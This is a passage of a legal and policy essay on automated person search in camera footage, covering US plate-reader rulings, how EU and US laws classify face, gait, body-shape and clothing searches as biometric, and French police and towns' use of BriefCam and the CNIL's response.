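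Hill looked at what the database let police do to any driver, while Davis and Lewis looked at how much the cameras had missed. The number of sightings does not explain the disagreement, since Kyle's car appeared fewer than two times a day and Schmidt's about 3.5 times. Most judges have so far sided with Davis and Lewis. Reason describes the challenges as almost uniformly unsuccessful, and a California judge dismissed one against San Jose the day after Hill's ruling. Bilyk (2026), in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate reader cameras*, reported that a federal appeals court in Chicago was preparing to consider Illinois's plate readers.

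None of these rulings settles the status of software that searches for people on foot. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that the old rule about public places doesn't fit such software, and that its use in real-time crime centres is a search under *Jones* and *Carpenter*. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. *Carpenter*'s remark about security cameras gives police a serious argument that this use isn't a search, and a network with large gaps may not meet the test that Davis applied. On the other hand, the Court noted in *Carpenter* that people regularly leave their cars. The software can still find them when they do, because cameras in lobbies, stations and hospitals can record people where plate readers can't.

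### Five things to check

A court asks whether police needed a warrant, but a resident or councillor judging whether a system amounts to mass surveillance can ask wider questions, which also apply to private operators.

The first consideration is coverage, which depends more on where people go than on the number of cameras. The test is whether someone could go through an ordinary day without being recorded often enough for the operator to reconstruct it. Coverage includes any other networks the operator can search.

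For retention, it is important to ask about the index separately from the video, because an operator can delete one and keep the other.

The next thing to establish is whether the index covers only people who were near one event or the whole population of the area.

The grounds for a search also matter. A search for a described suspect in a named crime is the narrowest. Searching by place and time will bring in more innocent people, and searching for a pattern of behaviour may bring in thousands. If the software accepts "investigation" as a reason, an officer can search without citing a crime.

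The last question is how much staff time each additional search takes. If a search takes ten minutes, an officer can run dozens in a shift. Counting the searches made for minor matters will show whether the time required still deters officers from searching.

| | Storeroom theft | BriefCam in French cases | Norfolk's plate readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One site | Recordings seized for the case | 176 cameras, plus other cities' |
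| Retention | Set by the owner | Until the work ends, according to BriefCam | 30 days when the drivers sued |
| Who is indexed | Everyone on the site | Everyone in those recordings | Every passing car |
| What starts a search | A known theft | A criminal investigation | Any "law enforcement purpose" |
| Staff time per search | Minutes | Loading time, then a quick search | Minutes or less |

No formula combines the five answers, but who is indexed and what starts a search should matter most. A shop that keeps video for a year and can search it easily still can't track where people go after they leave. A system becomes mass surveillance when it records enough of daily life to reconstruct the routes of people nobody suspects, and officials can look up someone's routes without first showing that the person is connected to a crime.

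By this standard, the storeroom search is not mass surveillance. The French cases generally aren't either, although a force that seized a whole town's recordings after every minor offence would come close. Norfolk's system is mass surveillance of drivers, even though Davis found no constitutional search, because gaps in the record protect people only if they happen to fall where those people wanted privacy. The system does not put pedestrians under mass surveillance as long as its cameras index only vehicles. However, some Flock cameras can already record people on foot, so a city could include pedestrians by changing only the software.

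## Does a search by clothing and build count as biometric identification?

Whether an appearance search counts as biometric identification depends on which law applies and on which features the neural network has learned to use, because the search compares embeddings of a whole person. A search by face counts under nearly all of the main European and American laws, but a search for the words "red jacket" does not count under any of them.

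Whether a search counts as biometric determines what an operator must do before running it. French investigators who searched footage for a two-coloured T-shirt needed a lawful purpose, because the footage was personal data under EU law. If the search was also biometric, they could run it only where strictly necessary and with extra safeguards. From December 2027, the police may also need a judge's permission for some biometric searches of recordings. The difference is greater for a shop, which usually needs explicit consent from everyone whose biometric data it uses and can't get it from every passer-by.

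### Three definitions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to businesses and most public bodies. A separate directive from 2016 covers police and prosecutors. Both define biometric data as personal data that are produced by "specific technical processing" of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Both give facial images and fingerprints as examples.

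Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", with exceptions such as explicit consent. Ordinary video of a face becomes biometric data only when software measures the face in a way that can single out the person.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses almost the same definition of biometric data as the GDPR but leaves out the words about unique identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the Act also covers systems that use people's bodies to sort them into groups or infer their emotions. A measurement of how someone walks could be too crude to identify them, and so fall outside the GDPR's definition, but still be biometric data under the AI Act.

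This wider definition does not by itself bring person search under the Act's strictest rules in this area, which apply only to *remote biometric identification*. A system must aim to identify people without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Act describes the aim of biometric identification as "establishing the identity of a natural person". On a narrow reading, that would exclude person re-identification, which doesn't require knowing the person's name.

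### Recognising someone without a name

European regulators have read "identification" more broadly. Video surveillance guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, describe a shop that stores templates of visitors' physical characteristics so that it can recognise them when they return and show them tailored advertisements on several screens. The Board treats this as unique identification from the start, even if the shop doesn't know anyone's name, because the system is meant to detect the same person coming back or entering another area.

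If the shop only estimated each visitor's age and gender to choose an advertisement, the Board would not apply Article 9, because the software would be sorting customers into groups without trying to find any of them again.

Cross-camera search has the same aim as the system for returning visitors, so not naming people doesn't exempt it from the GDPR. But the Board's example depends on physical characteristics, which don't include clothing.

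A vendor could also argue, in line with Goldmeier's concession about BriefCam, that its embeddings aren't precise enough to "allow or confirm" anyone's identity. This is a reasonable argument for a weak product, though making it could undercut the vendor's marketing. The argument weakens as accuracy improves, so a software update could turn an ordinary search into a biometric one even if the customer uses it the same way.

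The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) that software for following people can count as biometric identification under the AI Act, for example when police want to see which way a suspect is escaping. The Commission infers this from the Act's rules on live identification. Those rules allow police to locate certain suspects, and following a suspect is a way to locate them.

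The 2026 draft repeats the point but adds that the software must rely on biometric data and compare it with a reference database. The European Commission accepts that a template made from a single picture of the suspect could be enough to serve as that database, and that a person can be identified without finding their legal name. An operator who clicks on one image and searches other cameras for the same person could therefore meet the database condition. The remaining question is whether the software draws biometric data from that image.

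Neither document binds the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The 2026 document is also a draft that the Commission published for comment in May.

### Four searches for the same man

Suppose police have a clip of a man in a red jacket robbing a kiosk, and recordings from 50 other cameras. They could look for him in four ways.

A search by face is the easiest to classify. The software measures a person's face to find that person again, which meets all three European definitions. In a similar example from the European Commission's draft, police take a kidnapper's face from a witness's video and look for it in footage from cameras along the likely escape route. The draft treats this as biometric identification even if nobody knows who the kidnapper is.

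A search by gait, the way someone walks, also counts as biometric identification under the AI Act. In another of the draft's examples, police compare a fugitive's stored gait profile with video from transport hubs. To count under the GDPR and the police directive, the gait measurement must also be distinctive enough to identify him.

Body shape is harder to classify than clothing. The AI Act's introductory text lists "body shape" and posture among the features that biometric identification may use, and the European Commission's draft mentions height and frame as part of a combination that could identify someone. But the draft also says that police who track a fleeing suspect across cameras by "clothing colour and body outline" are not using biometric data, provided the software does not extract or match biometric features.

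Matching one body outline with another seems to require measuring a body. The example makes sense if the software uses the outline only to keep track of where the man is in the picture. But if it uses his shoulders and height to tell him apart from someone else in a red jacket, the example seems to contradict the Act's list.

A search for the words "red jacket" is not biometric, since a jacket is not part of the body. The draft excludes software that follows someone with "a red scarf or a blue jacket", along with searches for logos, bags and number plates. If such a search uses personal data, the GDPR or the police directive still applies.

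When an officer types a description of a jacket, free-text search software may compare it with stored embeddings of whole people. If those embeddings contain enough information about bodies to identify someone, and the operator also uses them for appearance search, the operator may be storing biometric data no matter what officers type. A product that stores only clothing labels avoids this problem.

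#### What an embedding contains

The fourth search uses an embedding of the man's whole appearance. A neural network trained on whole-body pictures does not separate clothes from bodies the way the Commission's examples do.

When people had changed clothes, the model in *QA-ReID* still found the right person in more than half of searches on one collection. A model that relied only on outfits should do little better than guessing in these tests, so this one must have used something that stayed the same, probably including the face, hair or build.

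That result doesn't necessarily hold for every product, because researchers trained the model on people in more than one outfit. A product trained on people who never changed clothes might depend much more on clothing. A regulator could test a product by filming volunteers in two completely different outfits, blurring their faces and checking whether the software still matched them. If it clearly did, that would show that the product used their bodies. A failure would be less conclusive, since the software might use build to some extent but not enough to find the right person by build alone.

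On the most natural reading, an embedding that can recognise someone by build is biometric data under the AI Act. It is also biometric data under the GDPR and the police directive if it is accurate enough to single that person out. An embedding that encodes only clothing falls outside all three definitions. A customer can't tell from the search screen which kind of embedding a product uses.

### Live searches by police

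If a search counts as remote biometric identification, the AI Act's rules depend on whether it is live. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) has banned "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions.

Police may search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may locate or identify suspects in crimes on a fixed list, which includes murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery. The crime must also carry a maximum prison sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

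Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, Article 5 lets them start first and request authorisation within 24 hours.

The limits on live face recognition are strict even when police have a good description of a suspect. In one European Commission example, police have a composite picture of a suspect in a series of burglaries and want to use live face recognition in the neighbourhood for a single weekend. They may not, because burglary isn't on the list of crimes that allow it. They also may not scan a festival crowd for anyone with an outstanding warrant, though they might be allowed to look for one wanted drug trafficker whom they had reason to expect there.

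The ban covers police and anyone acting for them, but not businesses acting for themselves. A shopping centre that uses live face recognition to find shoplifters breaks the ban only if it does so on police instructions. The GDPR may still prohibit a shopping centre from doing this for itself. The 2025 guidelines mention a Dutch supermarket that was not allowed to use live face recognition against shoplifters because it had neither explicit consent nor another suitable legal basis.

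"Real-time" includes searches with a short delay, so police can't avoid the ban by recording the video and searching it a minute later. The European Commission suggests that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. A quick police search by face for someone still inside Charles de Gaulle airport would therefore probably count as real-time. The ban would not cover a search for the same person's jacket, however quick, or a live watch list for anyone in scrubs.

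### Searches of recordings

Most police searches described so far used recordings, which fall under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, a provision that does not apply yet. Once it does, police will need to request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, to use remote biometric identification in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted offender, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page explains. The request must go to a judicial authority, or to an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review.

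If that authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it. They can keep the original video if they obtained it lawfully. They must record every use of the system in the case file and report on their use each year. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the software's output alone.

French case files never mentioned BriefCam. The duty to record every use would correct that, but only for biometric searches. An officer who found a suspect by searching for his T-shirt could still leave the software out of the file, unless national law required otherwise.

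The authorisation rule exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect", if police base it on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The European Commission explains that police can search for who someone is without authorisation, but need it to find out where a particular suspect is or has been. Comparing the kiosk robber's face with a police database would usually be exempt, but police would need authorisation to search camera networks repeatedly to map the movements of a suspect whose identity they already know.

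On this account, reconstructing a suspect's route by face needs authorisation. Other examples in the draft make the boundary less clear. If police ask an airport to search its cameras for a man whose picture they found on social media, the first search counts as initial identification, even though police are also trying to find out where he is. Only searches after a match need authorisation.

The draft also excludes much crime-scene analysis. Police may use software to group and follow people in footage directly connected with the scene, and the software may compare their faces. The European Commission doesn't consider this remote biometric identification, because police are trying to understand what happened and aren't matching anyone against an outside database.

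But elsewhere the draft requires authorisation for searching footage from around a crime scene to find where a likely offender came from or went. An officer could use the same software on the same recordings in both cases, and the difference is whether the police have already settled on a suspect. French use of BriefCam on seized recordings could begin as crime-scene analysis and become a targeted search once the investigator chose someone to follow. An officer who wanted to avoid asking a judge would have a reason to delay calling that person a suspect.

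No exemption allows untargeted use. The draft's examples of forbidden searches include running face recognition, without a specific suspect, on everyone who appeared in a city centre over a weekend or everyone filmed at a demonstration.

### Searching by description

An attribute search may use biometric data without identifying anyone. The AI Act calls this *biometric categorisation*, which means assigning people to categories by their biometric data. The European Commission gives the example of a witness who describes a thin woman in her mid-thirties, 160 to 165 centimetres tall, with light skin, dark hair and brown eyes. Software that filters footage for women who match this description is categorising people, even though police are looking for one particular woman.

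The Act's high-risk duties apply to categorisation only if the system infers a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnic origin or health. Age and gender don't count as sensitive. The search for the thin woman would therefore need no authorisation under Article 26(10), even though she might be the only person in a quiet street who fits the description.

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including by police. The European Commission distinguishes between inferring race, which the Act bans, and sorting people by skin colour, which it does not. This is a fine distinction for street cameras, because an officer looking for people of a particular race can search by skin colour instead.

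The guidelines exclude clothes and accessories, such as scarves and crosses, from biometric categorisation. A search for women in headscarves would mostly find Muslims, but the Act's ban on inferring religion from biometric data would not apply, because the search relies on the women's scarves rather than their bodies.

The GDPR and the police directive partly fill this gap. Both give special protection to data that reveal religious beliefs or political opinions, whether or not the data are biometric. The European Data Protection Board says images of identifiable people at a strike or political event could reveal their opinions. By the same reasoning, a search for people wearing headscarves could reveal their religion and so require the same kind of special justification as a biometric search.

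The AI Act has a separate high-risk category for some systems that police use to profile people while investigating crime. The European Commission's account of profiling includes evaluating someone's behaviour, location or movements. A system that looked for suspicious journeys might therefore fall into this category even if it used no biometric data. A simple search for a jacket probably would not, because it doesn't evaluate the person wearing it.

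### The delay until December 2027

Article 26(10) was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

The amendment does not name Article 26(10), but its new starting date almost certainly applies to that provision. It sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for "Chapter III, Sections 1, 2, and 3" of the AI Act for the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification. Article 26 is in Section 3, and the only exception to the new date is Article 6(5), which concerns guidelines from the Commission. The authorisation rule, its 48-hour limit and the ban on untargeted searches of recordings therefore all moved to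 that date.

The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already in service before the new date from these duties unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that installs face search in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than three years before the Act requires a judge's authorisation. A private company that does the same might never have to meet the high-risk duties for that system.

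In the meantime, the ban on live identification remains in force. When police search recordings, they must follow their own country's law and the 2016 directive, which allows biometric identification only where strictly necessary. Governments don't have to wait for the AI Act, and Article 26(10) of the Act allows them to adopt stricter rules on searches of recordings.

### American laws about faces

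The United States has no national law like the GDPR, and its city bans mostly concern faces. The definitions in San Francisco's 2019 ordinance and Boston's 2020 ban, for example, do not cover clothing, gait or build. San Francisco defines face recognition as an automated or partly automated process that helps identify or verify someone "based on an individual's face". Boston's definition also covers capturing information about a person, but only from the "physical characteristics of an individual's face".

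A whole-person embedding could still fall under these bans if the network used the face. Opponents would have the better argument under Boston's wording, because the software would be capturing information from a face even if it never produced a name. A vendor could avoid the dispute by blurring faces before the network processes the images. The software might then find the same man by his build and jacket without breaking either ban.

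A California law that expired at the start of 2023 used broader language. It barred police from using biometric surveillance with body cameras, and it covered any "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristic" that could establish someone's identity, alone or combined with other information. That would include gait and, in many cases, build, but not clothes.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, limits biometric identifiers to fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. It expressly excludes photographs and "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color", and it doesn't list gait. The act requires private companies to get written permission before they collect these identifiers, and lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per deliberate or reckless one. It doesn't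 apply to government agencies or to their contractors when working for them.

An Illinois shop that searches only by jacket is therefore safe under the act, but adding a product that uses face embeddings could expose it to lawsuits. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), however, a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover the numerical "face signatures" that Facebook computed from photographs of a man who had no account, because they could not identify him. A shop might argue the same about the face embedding of an unknown customer, although its case would be weaker if it kept the embedding to recognise that customer again.

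Veritone's chief executive presented Track as a tool for places where police may not track faces. He is largely right that the American bans allow it, provided the software really ignores the face. The ACLU objected that Track raises many of the same privacy problems as face recognition.

San Francisco's reasons for its ban support the ACLU's position. The ordinance warned that face recognition would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. Nobody has published figures on whether Track makes more mistakes with some racial groups than with others. But police can monitor someone's day by coat and backpack as well as by face, and the city's definition covers only faces. The ordinance also requires approval for surveillance technology more generally, so a search outside the ban may still be subject to local control.

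Because people change their clothes, appearance search is a close substitute for face recognition when police want to reconstruct someone's movements over one afternoon, but a poor one when they want to know who that person is.

| Search | GDPR and police directive | AI Act rules on remote identification | San Francisco and Boston bans | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Biometric | Inside | Inside | Inside, for private companies |
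| Gait | Biometric if it can single someone out | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Body shape | Biometric if it can single someone out | Disputed | Outside | Outside |
| Whole-person embedding | Depends on the features used and their accuracy | Depends on the features used | Outside if it ignores the face | Outside if it ignores the face |
| "Red jacket" | Not biometric | Outside | Outside | Outside |

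Blurring faces is therefore enough to exempt a product from the American laws in the table. In Europe, the product would also have to ignore the rest of the body, and under the GDPR the organisation using it must be able to show its compliance.

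## What happened when France applied its law to this software?

French police used BriefCam for eight years before the interior ministry settled which law applied to it. The ministry chose rules from 2012, which required a magistrate's permission in each case and a note in the case file. Investigators had not sought the permission or written the note. The public learned of the software in November 2023, when the investigative news outlet Disclose published *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software*. A year later the CNIL, France's data protection authority, ordered the ministry to comply.

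### Bought after a trade fair

Officers from Seine-et-Marne, east of Paris, came across BriefCam at Milipol, a security trade fair. The French distributor lent them a copy to test in 2015, and they bought it. An officer in the Toulouse area discovered it the same way and got a direct superior's permission to buy it in 2017. The terrorist attacks of 2015 had left the police with far more video than they could watch, but nobody at national level had drawn up a plan.

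The gendarmerie, the military force that polices much of the countryside, had a similar experience in 2017. After an eight-year-old girl, Maëlys, disappeared from a wedding party, 15 investigators spent seven days going through the footage. That December the gendarmerie ordered BriefCam for 37 units at a cost of €587,000. The police spent about €700,000 on 32 licences over the years.

According to Duthe and colleagues, neither force assessed the legal position before buying the software, locally or centrally. The way they bought it made the legal check easier to overlook. When the state builds its own program, lawyers look at it during development, but BriefCam came ready-made. Much of the money came from funds that hold assets seized from criminals, so the purchases didn't go through the usual multi-year budgets. The state's central purchasing body listed video-analysis software in its catalogue,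 but passed on only the vendors' sales documents and left buyers to check the law themselves.

In February 2024 the inspectorates counted 57 working licences. Police services declared 177 uses between 2015 and 2023, and gendarmerie units declared 386 in 2022 and 2023 alone. Nobody had kept a full record of uses, so these counts come mainly from users' memories, and the inspectorates treat the total of 563 as a minimum. One Toulouse unit accounted for 55 of the police uses, while seven of the 18 police services that had BriefCam had used it once or not at all. The two forces spent roughly €2,300 per declared use, but the true cost per use must be lower because the gendarmerie's count leaves out its first four years.

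Few investigators knew that the police owned the software, and those who did had to take their recordings to an office that had it, so the police ran few searches. As a result, the ministry's lawyers, who were busy with police databases holding millions of records, regarded BriefCam as a minor matter.

### Eight years to find the right law

French criminal procedure has a category called *logiciels de rapprochement judiciaire*, software for linking judicial evidence. The law describes it as software that makes information about how offenders operate easier to use and link. One such program compares suspects' bank statements with their phone records.

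BriefCam only picks out clips for the investigator to watch. It doesn't compare one set of records with another or produce a chart for the case file, so on a narrow reading it would fall outside the category. On a broader reading it belongs there, because finding the right clip helps investigators link evidence. The ministry chose the broader reading. Duthe and colleagues support that choice, and add that the label also helps with appearances, because the law forbids using such software for administrative policing (keeping order rather than solving crimes). The label therefore supports the ministry's assurance that nobody used BriefCam on live video.

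The ministry could have reached this answer much earlier. In February 2017, police headquarters sent the ministry's legal department a draft decree on video analysis, which didn't name BriefCam, and got no reply. When the Paris police asked about BriefCam by name in 2019, the lawyers examined it under general data protection law and did not consider the linking category. Gendarmerie staff told CNIL inspectors that the lawyers settled on that category only in January 2023, according to the CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024).

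The category carries duties towards the court and duties towards the regulator.

| Duty | What happened with BriefCam |
|---|---|
| A magistrate authorises the software in each case | Investigators never asked for authorisation to use BriefCam |
| The case file mentions the authorisation and the use, and a report follows when the inquiry closes | No file mentioned it between 2015 and 2023 |
| The force sends the CNIL a compliance declaration before first use | Police: December 2023. Gendarmerie: October 2024 |
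| The force carries out an impact assessment | Police: January 2024. Gendarmerie: October 2024 |

The magistrate's authorisation is a weaker check than it sounds. When police investigate an offence that has just been committed, the law treats the authorisation as given unless the prosecutor objects. In other cases, magistrates tend to authorise linking software without naming a program.

Duthe and colleagues suggest that one of these general authorisations might rescue an old case if a defendant challenged the use of BriefCam. They add that a challenge is unlikely, because the software doesn't appear in the file. The police's failure to record the software there, as required, made it very hard for anyone to complain that they had used it without authorisation.

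The impact assessment became compulsory in June 2019, and the CNIL generally allowed organisations two years to catch up. Even counting from the end of that period, both forces were more than two years late. The CNIL rejected the idea that trials were exempt, so the forces could not have avoided the assessment by calling a deployment a test. Doing the assessment before buying the software would also have given them a natural opportunity to ask how often it picks out the wrong person.

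The inspectorates believe the investigators acted in good faith. Officers thought of BriefCam as a "super video recorder", their superiors had often supplied it, and it ran on a computer with no connection to any police database. An investigator in Toulouse may well have had no idea that nobody had declared the tool to the CNIL, but emails that Disclose obtained show that some officials knew this about three years before the story broke. At the end of 2020 one police official wrote that, since the tool had not been declared, "it seems preferable not to talk about it". Some months later, another senior officer noted that headquarters had never declared it.

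Legal advice alone did not make the use of BriefCam comply with the law either. The ministry's lawyers reached their conclusion in January 2023, but by July the police had declared the program meant to replace BriefCam and not BriefCam itself. The gendarmerie suspended its use of BriefCam on 17 November. The police declared BriefCam on 14 December, a month after Disclose's article, and then told investigators to stop using it until the inspectorates had reported.

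### The function nobody had ordered

BriefCam had no face recognition when the police first bought it. The vendor added the function in its November 2018 update without specifically telling users. It was on by default, and only the software's administrator could turn it off. By 2024, 29 licences included it, though some ran on computers without the graphics card it needed. The inspectorates found no sign that any service had asked for the function.

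In February 2023, police headquarters emailed the services that had BriefCam to remind them that all face matching in such software was forbidden, but the gendarmerie sent no reminder.

That summer, after the riots that followed a police shooting, investigators loaded photographs of suspected rioters into BriefCam. Some came from the national criminal-records database, the only one in which French law let investigators search for suspects with face recognition. BriefCam found some of these people in street footage. The images didn't show them causing damage, and further inquiries ruled out their involvement, so the police did not arrest them. The inspectorates call this the only known use of the function and accept that it was illegal.

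They also present it as proof that a human still has to interpret the video. That is partly fair, since the officers evidently looked at what people were doing before deciding to pursue them. But the software had apparently recognised the right people, so the case doesn't show what the officers would have done if the software had matched an innocent person's photograph with a rioter who looked similar.

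#### Once, or many times?

Disclose had reported, citing a source within the police, that officers were actively using face recognition without supervision or a judicial request, and that anyone whose service had BriefCam could send in a photograph or video. The inspectorates found face recognition in one use out of 563. BriefCam's audit log could not settle the matter. It deleted entries after a year and had never recorded which functions an operator used, such as whether an officer had searched for a face or a T-shirt.

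Duthe and colleagues therefore had to ask the users, and said they were certain of the users' good faith. The CNIL's inspectors could not examine the equipment because staff at the gendarmerie's central criminal-intelligence unit had uninstalled it two months before the inspectors visited in May 2024.

The one admitted use is a minimum, and the people who admitted it had an obvious reason not to admit to more. Even so, the real number may well be low, though neither side can prove it. Street footage is often too poor for face recognition, many robbers cover their faces, and the investigators who spoke to the inspectorates cared more about searching by clothing and vehicle colour. Disclose's claim of active use rests on one unnamed source.

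The same problem has come up with another police tool, the face-matching software included since January 2022 on the phones issued to all French police officers and gendarmes. Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* describes a later Disclose investigation, which again could not establish how many of the searches were illegal.

#### Where the inspectorates and the CNIL disagree

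The CNIL says an update added face recognition in 2022, while the inspectorates say it was added in 2018. The 2018 date is right for the product, since American trade journalists wrote about the function that year. The CNIL got its date while inspecting the gendarmerie's central unit, so 2022 may refer only to that unit's copy. But the inspectorates say the unit updated its copy in June 2023, so the two accounts still don't quite match.

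They also disagree about what the function did. Gendarmes told the CNIL that, despite its name, it worked more like a search for similar appearance, because it was less effective than the face matching in the criminal-records database and could start from a photograph of someone's back. The inspectorates had no doubt that it was facial recognition, and cite the vendor's explanation that it measures features such as the distance between the eyes. The CNIL agreed with the inspectorates after reading an internal note on BriefCam. It dates the note to January 2023, several months before the riots the note supposedly describes, and probably meant January 2024.

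This disagreement affects more than one case. The same program offered both search by face, which was illegal, and search by appearance, which was not, and people who used it described the difference in incompatible ways. The European definitions depend on whether a search uses biometric data, and the CNIL did not decide whether BriefCam's appearance search does. It told the ministry that the ministry itself is responsible for making sure it doesn't.

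The inspectorates state that investigators never requested the magistrate's authorisation for BriefCam. The CNIL says only that the police probably did not properly follow the rule requiring it.

### The inspectorates' case for keeping it

Duthe and colleagues criticised almost everything about how the two forces had acquired BriefCam. They still recommended that the police lift their suspension "without delay" and that investigators in both forces use the software until a replacement was ready.

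The inspectorates mainly argue that investigators already have the right to seize and watch the video, but in the largest cases cannot get through it by hand. By the time of the report, the police had declared the software, so they saw no legal reason to keep it switched off. Because of the suspension, the gendarmerie's central unit had turned away three or four requests from investigators who needed help with large amounts of video.

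This argument is well supported on the law, since the CNIL agrees that police may use such software on recordings in a criminal inquiry if they follow the rules. The evidence that the software is effective is weaker. The inspectorates say that BriefCam helped to solve several cases, some of them serious, but they don't say how many of the 563 uses produced a useful lead.

One of the inspectorates belongs to the police and another to the gendarmerie, and the police inspectorate had itself held two BriefCam licences since 2021. These ties are a reason to treat the inspectorates' confidence in what users told them with some caution, though they don't make the findings wrong, and many of the findings embarrass both forces.

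Their proposal for future trials is harder to defend. They argue that French law is too slow for testing new tools, because software that handles sensitive data usually needs a decree and a prior opinion from the CNIL. During a trial, they would let a force send the CNIL a declaration and a simplified impact assessment instead. A magistrate would still have to authorise each use of software in the linking category. Outsiders would help to evaluate the trial, which would be an improvement. But the main protection at the start would be a declaration and an assessment, which both forces had failed to produce for BriefCam.

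### What the CNIL ordered

The CNIL issued its decision on 15 November 2024 and published it three weeks later. It formally reminded the ministry of its obligations for past years. It also gave the ministry two months to send the missing declarations, carry out the missing impact assessments, prevent the use of face recognition in all its linking software, and show that it had done so.

The order on face recognition went further than the email from police headquarters. In the CNIL's view, the ministry broke the law through the search after the riots and also by leaving the function available to officers, and telling them not to use it was not enough. The CNIL suggested locking the function behind an administrator's account, with an automatic alert if anyone switched it back on, and said a version without face recognition would be better still.

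By then BriefCam had such a version, which it had announced in December 2023, a month after Disclose's article. BriefCam's owner, Canon, stopped selling the function in France in January 2024, almost a year before the regulator's order, but existing customers still had the old versions.

In addition to the BriefCam lapse, the CNIL found that the Paris police had used Axiom and Physical Analyzer, two programs for collecting digital evidence, without any declaration or impact assessment. It also asked the ministry to finish amending the 2012 decree to mention video analysis explicitly, which would save future buyers from arguing over which category the software falls into.

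The CNIL did not impose a fine, and French law does not allow it to fine the state. If the ministry met the deadline, the case would close.

There is also no public sign that any official suffered consequences. In a written question to the government, *Utilisation illégale du logiciel Briefcam par la police nationale*, the opposition deputy Saintoul asked what sanctions or prosecutions had followed. The ministry's answer of June 2025 describes the current safeguards at length but mentions no sanctions or prosecutions. According to the ministry, only individually authorised officers may now use the software, on a computer without an internet connection.

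### The towns

Towns and groups of towns own most of the cameras on French streets, and many bought their own analysis software. BriefCam's European sales director told Disclose that more than a hundred French towns had equipped their municipal police with it. Municipal officers can't carry out criminal investigations, but the inspectorates learned that investigators sometimes ask a town's control room to check whether a recording contains anything useful before seizing it, and that the operators may use the town's software to do so. Duthe and colleagues admit that this could raise legal questions. The practice also means that some searches took place before any formal seizure and were left out of the national count of 563.

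#### Urgent rulings in 2023

Within days of Disclose's article, campaigners challenged three local authorities in court. They used an urgent procedure in which a judge intervenes only against a serious and obvious violation of a basic freedom. On 22 November 2023, a judge in Caen ordered Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of communes around Deauville in Normandy, to delete the data it had collected with BriefCam. It responded by hiring consultants to examine the software. CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique* lists face recognition among the software's functions.

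Urgent applications against Nice and Roubaix failed the same month. In December the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the Caen order. Urgent cases must meet a high bar, so these defeats did not mean that the software was lawful. The cases did at least confirm publicly that all three authorities had it.

#### What the CNIL found in eight towns

The CNIL then inspected eight towns and reported its findings in *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024). It found no use of face recognition, but it found that the towns used their software in three different ways.

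Some towns used the software to detect likely offences in live video, such as illegal parking, or "abnormal" events, such as people gathering. The CNIL considers this prohibited in principle. Others used it to count pedestrians, bicycles and lorries, which is legal if the town properly informs people, but some had not. Towns also used it to search recordings in response to judicial requests, for instance to find a number plate. The CNIL accepts this if the search is necessary and the system is secure, but municipal officers may not start such a search on their own initiative. The CNIL sent formal notices to six of the eight towns.

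In January 2025 the administrative court in Grenoble ordered Moirans, a small town in south-eastern France, to stop using BriefCam. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net had brought the case. The court took a harder line than the CNIL, which had said seven weeks earlier that towns could use such software for judicial requests.

#### Nice and the parked cars

The most authoritative ruling came a year later and concerned illegal parking, not finding people. Nice wanted software to monitor the street outside its schools during opening hours, detect vehicles parking illegally and alert the municipal police. In May 2025 the CNIL advised that French law did not allow this, and Nice asked the Conseil d'État to annul the opinion.

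In *Municipality of Nice* (30 January 2026), the Conseil d'État ruled against Nice. French law lists the purposes for which towns may put cameras on public roads, including traffic offences, but it doesn't mention algorithms. The court held that this law therefore didn't authorise software for the "systematic and automated analysis" of the images, and that no other law did. Nice had also argued that its system wasn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The court replied that even if that were true, the system would still need a basis in French law.

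The decision directly covers one live system that looks for parked cars, but its reasoning applies more widely because it depends on the automated analysis of street video, whatever the software looks for. If a town needs a new law before software may spot a badly parked car, it is hard to see how it could follow a pedestrian live by the colour of a coat without one. In the American courts, by contrast, the drivers in Norfolk had to show that the Constitution forbade the cameras.

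The ruling doesn't prevent investigators from searching seized recordings, since the code of criminal procedure provides for linking software. Nice waited almost three years for this final answer after the CNIL inspected the town in April 2023.

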